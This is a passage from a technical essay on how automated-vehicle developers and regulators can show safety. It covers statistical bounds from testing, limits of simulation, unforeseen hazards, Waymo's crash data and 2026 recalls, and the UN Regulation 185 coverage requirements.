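After a single pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 95 per cent. After ten passes it could be as high as 26 per cent, and after 1,000 as high as 0.3 per cent.

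The same bound applies to the total failure probability p(F) if the developer draws the scenarios as often as they occur on the road: n passes without a failure give p(F) ≤ 3/n. It changes if the developer spreads the tests differently. Let eᵢ be the exposure of category i, here its probability per encounter, and mᵢ the number of passed tests in it. With no failures and many tests in every category, the bound is approximately

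p(F) ≤ 3 × (largest value of eᵢ/mᵢ),

because all the remaining failures could be in the category with the fewest tests relative to its exposure. Take 200 categories with 1,000 tests each, and suppose one of them makes up 40 per cent of encounters. The bound is then 3 × 0.4/1,000, or 1.2 × 10⁻³. If the same 200,000 tests had followed road frequencies, it would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 80 times lower. Even spreading can be better at finding a fault in a rare category, but when it finds none, the result supports a weaker statement about overall risk.

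In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated fleet has a rate no higher than that, it would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes far longer, about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires nearly a hundred deaths.

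These figures apply when the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same throughout. If a software update changes how the vehicle drives, the developer must either drive another 275 million miles or argue that the update did not make the vehicle more dangerous. Miles driven in a dry city also provide little evidence about safety in snow.

### When simulated passes count

Simulation seems to solve the problem of distance, because a developer can run hundreds of millions of tests. The difficulty is that a scenario can end in a crash on the road and a pass in the simulator. Let F be the set of scenarios that would fail on the road, G the set that fail in the simulator, and d the probability that a road encounter belongs to F but not to G. Every real failure either belongs to G or contributes to d, so

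p(F) ≤ p(G) + d.

If a vehicle passes n simulated scenarios drawn from the correct road distribution, its probability of failure p(F) is at most 3/n + d, with 95% confidence, where d is the probability of a failure that the simulator misses. If d is 10⁻⁶, a billion passes reduce 3/n to 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the bound stays slightly above 10⁻⁶ however many more runs the developer adds. To show that d is below 10⁻⁷ by comparing random road encounters with their simulated copies, the developer would need 30 million comparisons with no missed failure. A developer with that many road encounters could bound p(F) directly, without the simulator.

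Replaying real failures is more efficient. If the simulator reproduces a fraction a of them, the real failure probability p(F) is at most p(G)/a, where p(G) is the simulated failure probability. For example, if the simulator misses half of all real failures, the real risk can be up to twice the simulated risk. If it reproduces 60 out of 60 independent real crashes, we can be 95 per cent confident that a is at least 95 per cent. But this holds only for failures like those 60. A new kind of failure may depend on something the simulator leaves out, such as how spray scatters laser light. And if engineers adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the 60 crashes, they need other crashes to test it.

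Published checks of simulators rarely go this far. In NVIDIA's comparison, described earlier, OmniDreams and an older simulator ranked four driving policies in the same order. A ranking can be right even if both simulators understate every policy's failure rate by a factor of a hundred. Feng and colleagues put a real car on a test track and surrounded it with simulated traffic, which removes errors in modelling the car's tyres and brakes. This setup cannot show whether the car's sensors would have detected real vehicles in the same positions.

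### Adding up known and unknown risk

Even with a perfect simulator, the tests cover only the categories somebody has thought of or observed. If the categories do not overlap, the failure probability per encounter is

p(F) = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + e_K f_K + M × u.

Here K is the number of known categories, and fᵢ is the failure rate within category i. M is the missing mass on the road, estimated from road data, and u is the failure rate within the categories that make up M. Multiplying each term by the average severity of its failures gives the expected harm.

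Suppose the target is a total below 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter. Testing has shown that the known categories together contribute at most 10⁻⁸, and the missing mass is 10⁻⁴. Without any information about u, the developer must allow for the vehicle failing in every unseen category. The upper bound on the total is then about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the target, and further tests of known categories can lower it by at most 10⁻⁸.

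To meet the target, u must be below 9 × 10⁻⁴, which means the vehicle must handle at least 9,991 out of 10,000 encounters of kinds that nobody has tested. Demonstrating this by driving would take about 3,300 such encounters without a failure. Only one encounter in 10,000 is of an untested kind, so the fleet would need about 33 million encounters to collect them. Shrinking the missing mass to 9 × 10⁻⁸ instead would also take about 33 million encounters, none of them in a new category. A developer with no categories at all could demonstrate the target with 30 million encounters without a failure. For a target this low, dividing scenarios into categories saves no driving unless something other than driving experience limits u.

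One candidate is a fallback in which the vehicle recognises that a situation is unfamiliar and stops. Suppose it overlooks 1 per cent of unfamiliar situations and always fails in those, and that stopping is dangerous in another 1 per cent. Then u is about 0.02 and M × u is 2 × 10⁻⁶, still 20 times the target. To get below the target, both rates would have to be under about one in 2,000. Stopping can itself create hazards. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo vehicles stuck at railway crossings and halted at junctions during a power cut.

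Changing the categories shifts risk between the terms but does not change the total. Finer categories leave more of the road's traffic unseen, which raises M. They also usually lower u, because many of the unseen cases then differ only slightly from tested ones. A developer can use that similarity as evidence for a low u, but has to justify doing so, because cases that look similar can require different responses. For example, a road under 5 centimetres of water closely resembles one under 50 centimetres in a camera image, but the safe response is very different.

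### Surprises that keep coming

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the unseen part may hardly shrink with experience. Developers often drive until something unexpected happens, fix the problem and drive on. This works if a few kinds of surprise account for most of the unexpected events, but not if there are an enormous number of kinds, each extremely rare. The heavy tail here is in the distribution of kinds of event, whereas the tails in the section on learned generators were extreme values of a quantity such as braking.

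In an invented example, two fleets each initially meet one surprise per million miles, and their developers permanently fix each kind of surprise after it first appears. The first fleet faces 100 possible kinds, each appearing once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles, its developers have almost certainly seen them all, and the expected rate of surprises has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. The second fleet faces a million kinds, each appearing once per trillion miles. After a billion miles, its developers have fixed about 1,000 kinds, and the rate of surprises has fallen by 0.1 per cent.

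Real hazards probably lie between these extremes. If the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k², the missing mass shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much driving. Developers can check which case they are in by counting repeats. After 100 million miles, the fleet with 100 possible kinds would have met about 63 of them, many of them more than once. Nearly all of the other fleet's 100 or so surprises would be of different kinds. Whether Koopman's argument holds is therefore partly an empirical question, although the answer depends on which surprises engineers count as the same kind.

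One reply is that engineers can prepare for many unforeseen hazards with one general ability. A vehicle that refuses to drive onto any surface it cannot identify as passable will handle floods, sinkholes and fresh concrete, even if nobody has listed the last of these as a hazard. Engineers can cite such abilities in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, to show that u is low. This works only if rare hazards have enough in common for one ability to handle many of them. General rules can also conflict, for instance when avoiding one hazard takes the vehicle into another.

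Another reply is that a developer does not start from ignorance. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and co-authors applied *conservative Bayesian inference* to automated vehicles in 2019. The method combines road testing with earlier evidence, while assuming the worst about everything that evidence leaves open. Suppose that design reviews, simulation and track tests justify a confidence c that the death rate is at most ε per mile, and the developer wants to show that it is at most r. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above r. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most r is at least

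c × e^(−nε) / [c × e^(−nε) + (1 − c) × e^(−nr)].

With ε = 10⁻⁹ and Kalra and Paddock's r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, a c of 90 per cent reduces the miles needed to reach 95 per cent confidence from 275 million to about 75 million. If c is only 50 per cent, the fleet needs about 297 million miles, slightly more than without any prior evidence. Coverage results could help to justify a high c, but only as far as the simulator and the scenario list behind them are trustworthy. If developers are too optimistic about those, they will start road testing with too high a value of c.

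A third reply is that a company that detects a new hazard can restrict every vehicle in its fleet within hours, so most kinds of surprise happen only a few times. This hardly helps in Koopman's extreme case, because the next surprise is almost always of a different kind. The risk would still be acceptable if surprises seldom caused harm. If one in a thousand led to a serious injury, the fleet with a million kinds of surprise would seriously injure somebody about once in a billion miles. The dispute then depends again on the value of u, and crash records provide some evidence about it.

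### Crash records of driverless fleets

A fleet's crash rate measures total risk without needing a list of categories. It includes hazards nobody foresaw, at their actual frequency, and reflects how real sensors and tyres perform. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, published an independent comparison. Its researchers started with 736 reports of automated-vehicle crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They judged that only 22 per cent of these were serious enough for people to have reported them to the police (Carrier Management, 2026), and mileage figures were available only for Waymo.

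Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that this rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data. At the human rate, there would have been about 200 crashes over that distance, so allowing for chance variation in the 64, the overall reduction would be between roughly 59 and 75 per cent. The researchers also had to judge which crashes were reportable, which adds uncertainty.

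Waymo's own figures cover more driving, and a company post of 24 September reports a total of 270 million autonomous miles (Waymo, 2026). On its safety data page, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had (841 fewer) and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer). Readers can estimate the underlying counts from these figures.

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Implied number for Waymo | Reported reduction |
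|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | about 94 | 6 or 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | about 44 | about 8 | 82% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The serious-injury figure is informative, although it rests on about three crashes. If chance in that count is the only source of error, the reduction in serious-injury crashes is between about 85 and 99 per cent. Errors in the human benchmark could widen this range.

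At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if the fleet had caused none over that distance, that record would not quite show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than theirs. In the 50 million miles that IIHS examined, the expected number is about half a death, so an absence of deaths would be very little evidence about the fleet's death rate. Waymo's total distance grew by about 70 million miles between February and September 2026, or roughly 10 million a month. At that pace it would take about 70 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, enough to estimate a death rate equal to the human one to within 20 per cent. A lower death rate would take even longer to estimate that closely.

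A good average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Suppose a new software version causes one extra injury crash per 100 million miles. Over 270 million miles, it would add about three crashes to a total of 185, which could easily vary by 27 in either direction by chance. Investigators would find the fault by examining individual incidents long before it showed in the crash rate.

Crash comparisons apply only to the driving they include. Waymo compared its vehicles with human benchmarks for surface streets, not freeways, on an earlier version of its data page with figures through December 2025. IIHS's data end in December 2024, and Paoletto reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Neither comparison therefore provides much evidence about the freeway service in which Waymo's vehicles repeatedly entered roadworks in 2026.

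### Floods and roadworks in 2026

In February 2026 Waymo presented its World Model, adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general video-based world model. Waymo said the model could generate "virtually any scene", including situations its fleet had never observed, as both camera images and lidar (laser range) data. Genie 3 had learned from many varied videos, so the World Model draws on much more than recordings of Waymo's own driving. Engineers can also change a scene by typing a description, altering the road layout or converting ordinary dashcam footage.

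The examples, which included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac, show that the system can produce such scenes on request. Engineers choose which scenes to request, so how often a scene appears in simulation does not indicate how often it happens in reality. The announcement gives no failure rates for the vehicle in these scenes and no measurements of how closely its simulated behaviour matches its behaviour on the road.

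On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted operations in places and weather where faster roads might flood. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), confirmed that the recall affected 3,791 vehicles and that a permanent remedy was still in development.

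The vehicle had detected the water, so a failure to notice it can't explain what happened. The flood in Waymo's demonstration was also on a different kind of road. A vehicle might stop reliably at the edge of a flooded cul-de-sac and still drive into water at 40 mph, where stopping suddenly is risky. "Flooded road" would be covered on a list of categories in either case.

The roadworks incidents began in the same month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April in which vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If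 the priorities were at fault, the May events are an example of general rules in conflict.

Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall on 8 June. In a letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the recall and gave the number of affected vehicles as 3,871. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the vehicle slow down when it might be in one.

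The closed-lane incidents that Rivers describes followed, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from its freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides elsewhere and on 19 November filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that it had no permanent remedy at the time. In November 2026 NHTSA also began examining whether the software update from the school-bus recall had worked, since most of the reported violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

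Counting incidents overstates the amount of independent evidence. The 13 construction-zone events that NHTSA's report lists for April and May happened on only three days, and several vehicles probably entered the same closure. A fleet running the same software can repeat one mistake many times in an hour, so a developer should count locations and days as well as vehicles.

Roadworks and school buses are also common in American traffic. In the risk formula, these failures belong mainly to the known categories, eᵢfᵢ. They would belong to the missing mass only if the categories were defined in much finer detail. The vehicle could have driven between the cones even if the catalogue of scenario categories had been complete.

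The public record does not show which scenarios Waymo used to test the recalled software. Its engineers may never have simulated a flood on a 40 mph road. They may have simulated one, and the vehicle passed because the simulated water or the pass criterion was wrong. They may also have found the failure and judged it rare enough to accept. The recalled software may also have been in use before the World Model was part of testing. The recalls therefore illustrate the gap between generating a kind of scenario and handling it on the road, but they are not evidence that the World Model caused that gap or failed to reveal it. Paoletto reports that Waymo has to prove its vehicles can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can resume driverless freeway service in California.

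## What do regulators and standards ask for in place of a proof of completeness?

The UN's new rules on automated driving, which date from June 2026, require a manufacturer to choose a way to measure scenario coverage, set a target and defend both in a safety case, which an authority then reviews. The manufacturer does not have to prove that its scenarios leave nothing out. The rules require "reasonable" coverage of foreseeable conditions but set no numerical threshold.

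### One set of requirements in two legal forms

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026). Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 serves as a template for national rules and falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

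Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice to member countries is dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast that the rules would take effect in about one month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

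NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that the 1998 agreement expects each country to start incorporating some or all of a GTR, and requires a written explanation from any country that cannot. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents, the United States is so far updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. China has gone further with a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative said the standard builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. The provisions GlobalAutoRegs summarises concern how a vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, not scenario coverage.

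### What a manufacturer has to show

Sections 6, 7 and 8 of the UN Regulation correspond to sections 4, 5 and 6 of the UN GTR. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes through the paragraphs on coverage.

| Paragraph of Regulation 185 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.13 (5.3.2.13 in the GTR) | A description of how the manufacturer identifies and generates normal, critical and failure situations, using data, expert knowledge and random methods |
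| 7.3.2.14 | A way of selecting scenarios that covers reasonably foreseeable conditions and explores the parameter space |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | The method, metrics and targets for reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | Test evidence with reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions and events, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | Enough combined coverage from virtual, track and real-world tests to support the safety case |
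| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Tests that are suitable in coverage, consistency and relevance |

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further in its interpretation than the paragraphs it cites. It says that miles driven do not count as evidence, yet paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 includes real-world tests. It also calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. An authority can reject a safety case because of poor coverage, but no paragraph in the table sets a threshold. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The European Union's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles had already set criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's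 safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios.

Annex 7 of the Regulation defines coverage as the degree to which scenarios "sufficiently" incorporate the driving situations needed to validate the requirements. Unlike a share of a list or a space, this can't be calculated without first deciding what is sufficient. The annex also allows coverage to be measured on the scenarios that go into the tests and on the abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them. If a test included a flooded road that the vehicle never reached, the road would count only towards the coverage of scenarios.

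"Reasonably foreseeable" is equally open to interpretation. A developer could define it by estimating how often vehicles encounter each category of scenario and testing every category above a cut-off, such as once per million hours of driving. But a cut-off based on frequency alone would leave out hazards that a particular fleet rarely encounters but any experienced driver could foresee, such as floods and freeway roadworks.

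### Showing that the simulator is credible

Section 5.2.1 of the GTR deals with the credibility of simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft covered even the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools.

A more useful requirement for judging generated scenarios came late in the drafting. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The World Forum's working party on automated vehicles had adopted amendments to the draft GTR in May, so the requirement probably entered the final text. Whether it also entered Regulation 185 is less clear, because GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the parallel amendments mentions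 renumbering, fallback and data recording but not this requirement.

For a learned generator, the limitations would include the zeros described earlier, such as a cap on braking or a filter that deletes certain scenarios. Disclosing them would help an assessor more than a general claim that the generator has full support. But a manufacturer can only document limitations it knows about. Similarly, according to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions but is less suited to showing resilience against unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

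### Can an assessor ask for missing scenarios?

A manufacturer that overlooks a kind of scenario when building its vehicle will probably overlook it when writing its tests. To address this, SAE proposed in April 2026 that an assessor could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests of them under an agreed protocol, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges to check that the evidence was representative.

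SAE's proposal does not appear to have entered the rules. A status report of 13 May, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists three proposals that the drafting group had accepted since January, and SAE's is not one of them. The idea could still influence the guidance document that accompanies both texts, which the working party submitted to the World Forum's session in November. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the May draft of that document explains and gives examples without adding obligations, so the guidance could not give assessors a power that the rules lack.

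The authority can also use confirmatory tests under paragraph 8.3.3.1 to check the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal to explain this paragraph, described by GlobalAutoRegs, has the assessor derive scenarios from the vehicle's ODD, its safety concept and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor who notices that the safety case has no scenario in which the view of a police officer is blocked could therefore test one. Confirmatory tests can expose particular gaps, but a few dozen of them provide little evidence of how many other gaps remain. An authority can also refuse approval if it finds the manufacturer's coverage insufficient, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to supply missing tests on request.

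An assessor who has examined several manufacturers can more easily see what one of them has left out. But to protect trade secrets, the Alliance asks that information obtained while assessing one company's system should not influence the assessment of another's. If authorities applied this request strictly, an assessor who learned of a hazard from one safety case could not look for it in the next. A new UN task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information, due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, might offer another way to share such knowledge.

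The assessment rules may also change. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 have no matching provision in section 8, and vice versa. In its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, it asks whether to keep, align, simplify or remove section 8, which contains three of the six paragraphs in the table.

### Evidence after the vehicle is on the road

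The rules address unforeseen scenarios mainly through in-service monitoring. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

What regulators learn depends on which events must be reported. The Alliance's comments criticise two of the draft's thresholds as too broad: an injury that needs medical attention and a vehicle that has to be towed away. Those two thresholds alone would not have covered robotaxis that entered closed freeway lanes without a collision. Consumer Reports asks for more context in any American version, including whether the vehicle had left its ODD and how many miles the fleet had driven. Regulators need the mileage to estimate a failure rate from the number of reported failures.

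Near-misses could provide earlier warning because there are more of them. A European Commission presentation to the drafting group, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of simple indicators on a US dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883). Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that an indicator of this accuracy would still raise many false alarms.

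### What the ISO and UL standards add

Standards give manufacturers methods for building the safety case that the UN rules require. ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The developer sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derives a validation target from it. For example, if the criterion is one dangerous event per 10 million kilometres, a suitable target is 30 million representative kilometres without such an event. The standard does not specify either figure.

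ISO 34502 to 34505 cover test scenarios. ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate safety using scenarios. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, its guidance applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for describing an ODD, ISO 34504 a way to categorize scenarios, and ISO 34505 a method for turning them into test cases. Together, these standards can help different developers count the same things, but they do not set a coverage percentage that developers must reach.

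UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It calls for developers to consider hazards they have not yet identified and to define indicators that, once vehicles are in use, would show that an assumption in the safety case was false. It sets no pass mark for coverage or crash rates.

When official rules give a number, it concerns risk. The EU's 2022 rule suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion and allows manufacturers to justify a different measure. Demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for a thousand vehicles running nonstop.

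### What each kind of coverage evidence could contribute

A positive-probability argument would not satisfy these provisions. It belongs in the description of how the manufacturer generates scenarios, but paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) requires metrics and targets, and the argument supplies neither. Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) concerns the evidence from tests, and the argument only describes tests that would happen if sampling never ended. A generator trained on recordings could not meet paragraph 7.3.2.13 by itself, because that paragraph also requires expert knowledge. A lower bound on q would be more useful. If q were at least 10⁻⁴ for every listed category, a manufacturer could use the coupon bound to justify its sample size.

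A coverage score fits paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) most directly because it is a metric and can have a target. The manufacturer still has to justify the denominator, and an assessor should ask how the score changes with finer cells or wider ranges. The test results matter separately from the score, because a more dangerous vehicle can score higher, as one did in Tu and colleagues' experiment.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) questions what full coverage would show, arguing that coverage criteria assume a consistency that automated vehicles may lack. For example, a vehicle that completes a motorway merge from the start of the slip road might choose a different manoeuvre and fail if it starts halfway along, though testers tend to assume that it would succeed from any point on the way. A safety case that relies on one test per cell therefore needs evidence that the vehicle behaves consistently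 within each cell.

Scores that ignore exposure are also hard to relate to risk. DGITM (2023), a directorate of the French transport ministry, asks how a limited selection of scenarios, chosen regardless of frequency, can be consistent with a risk calculation that weights every event by its frequency and severity. A manufacturer can answer this by using the selected scenarios to find failures and exposure data to estimate how much those failures matter. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) describes European and UN work as combining a limited number of "essential" scenarios, generation methods meant to produce the widest foreseeable range of scenarios, and feedback from vehicles in use.

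None of the provisions in the table mentions missing mass, but an estimate of it could support a claim that the catalogue of scenarios reflects real traffic. The estimate would have to come from road recordings, not the generator's output. Monitoring could then check it. Suppose a manufacturer has 500,000 independent recorded encounters, and 25 categories appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a fleet with 10 million encounters a month should meet about 500 encounters of unlisted kinds in its first month. If it meets 5,000, the recordings did not represent the fleet's traffic, and the manufacturer has to revise that part of the safety case. The manufacturer would have to count these encounters itself, since crash reports would miss most of those the vehicle handled well.

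### The dispute over "sufficient"

Supporters of the flexible approach argue that a regulator should specify results and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, praises the draft GTR for stating what a vehicle must accomplish without prescribing sensors or algorithms. Vehicles also differ too much for a single fixed list of tests, since a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi share few scenarios, and developers would soon train their systems to pass it. A manufacturer could also meet a required coverage percentage by making its cells larger.

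The Alliance supports flexible methods but objects that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient", which it warns would "effectively create an infinite test space". It also opposes review before deployment in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for. Consumer Reports is also concerned about vague criteria, but it wants independent evaluation because it fears that safety cases will otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA also asks for third-party review.

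Consumer Reports has the stronger case on review. If the manufacturer chooses the metric, the categories and the target, the main protection against self-serving choices is that an outsider can challenge them. The Alliance's point about capacity is still serious, because a reviewer who cannot rerun the simulations or question the categories will mostly be checking paperwork.

The gap matters more under Regulation 185 because countries recognise each other's approvals. One authority might accept a thousand tests per category and another demand a hundred thousand, yet an approval from either would be valid in both countries. According to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative told Switzerland that the draft's competence requirements applied only to authorities granting an approval, not to those receiving one. Manufacturers could then favour the least demanding authority,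 unless the authorities come to agree on what is enough. Workshops on applying the rules began in October 2026. The plan for the next phase, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, includes at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.
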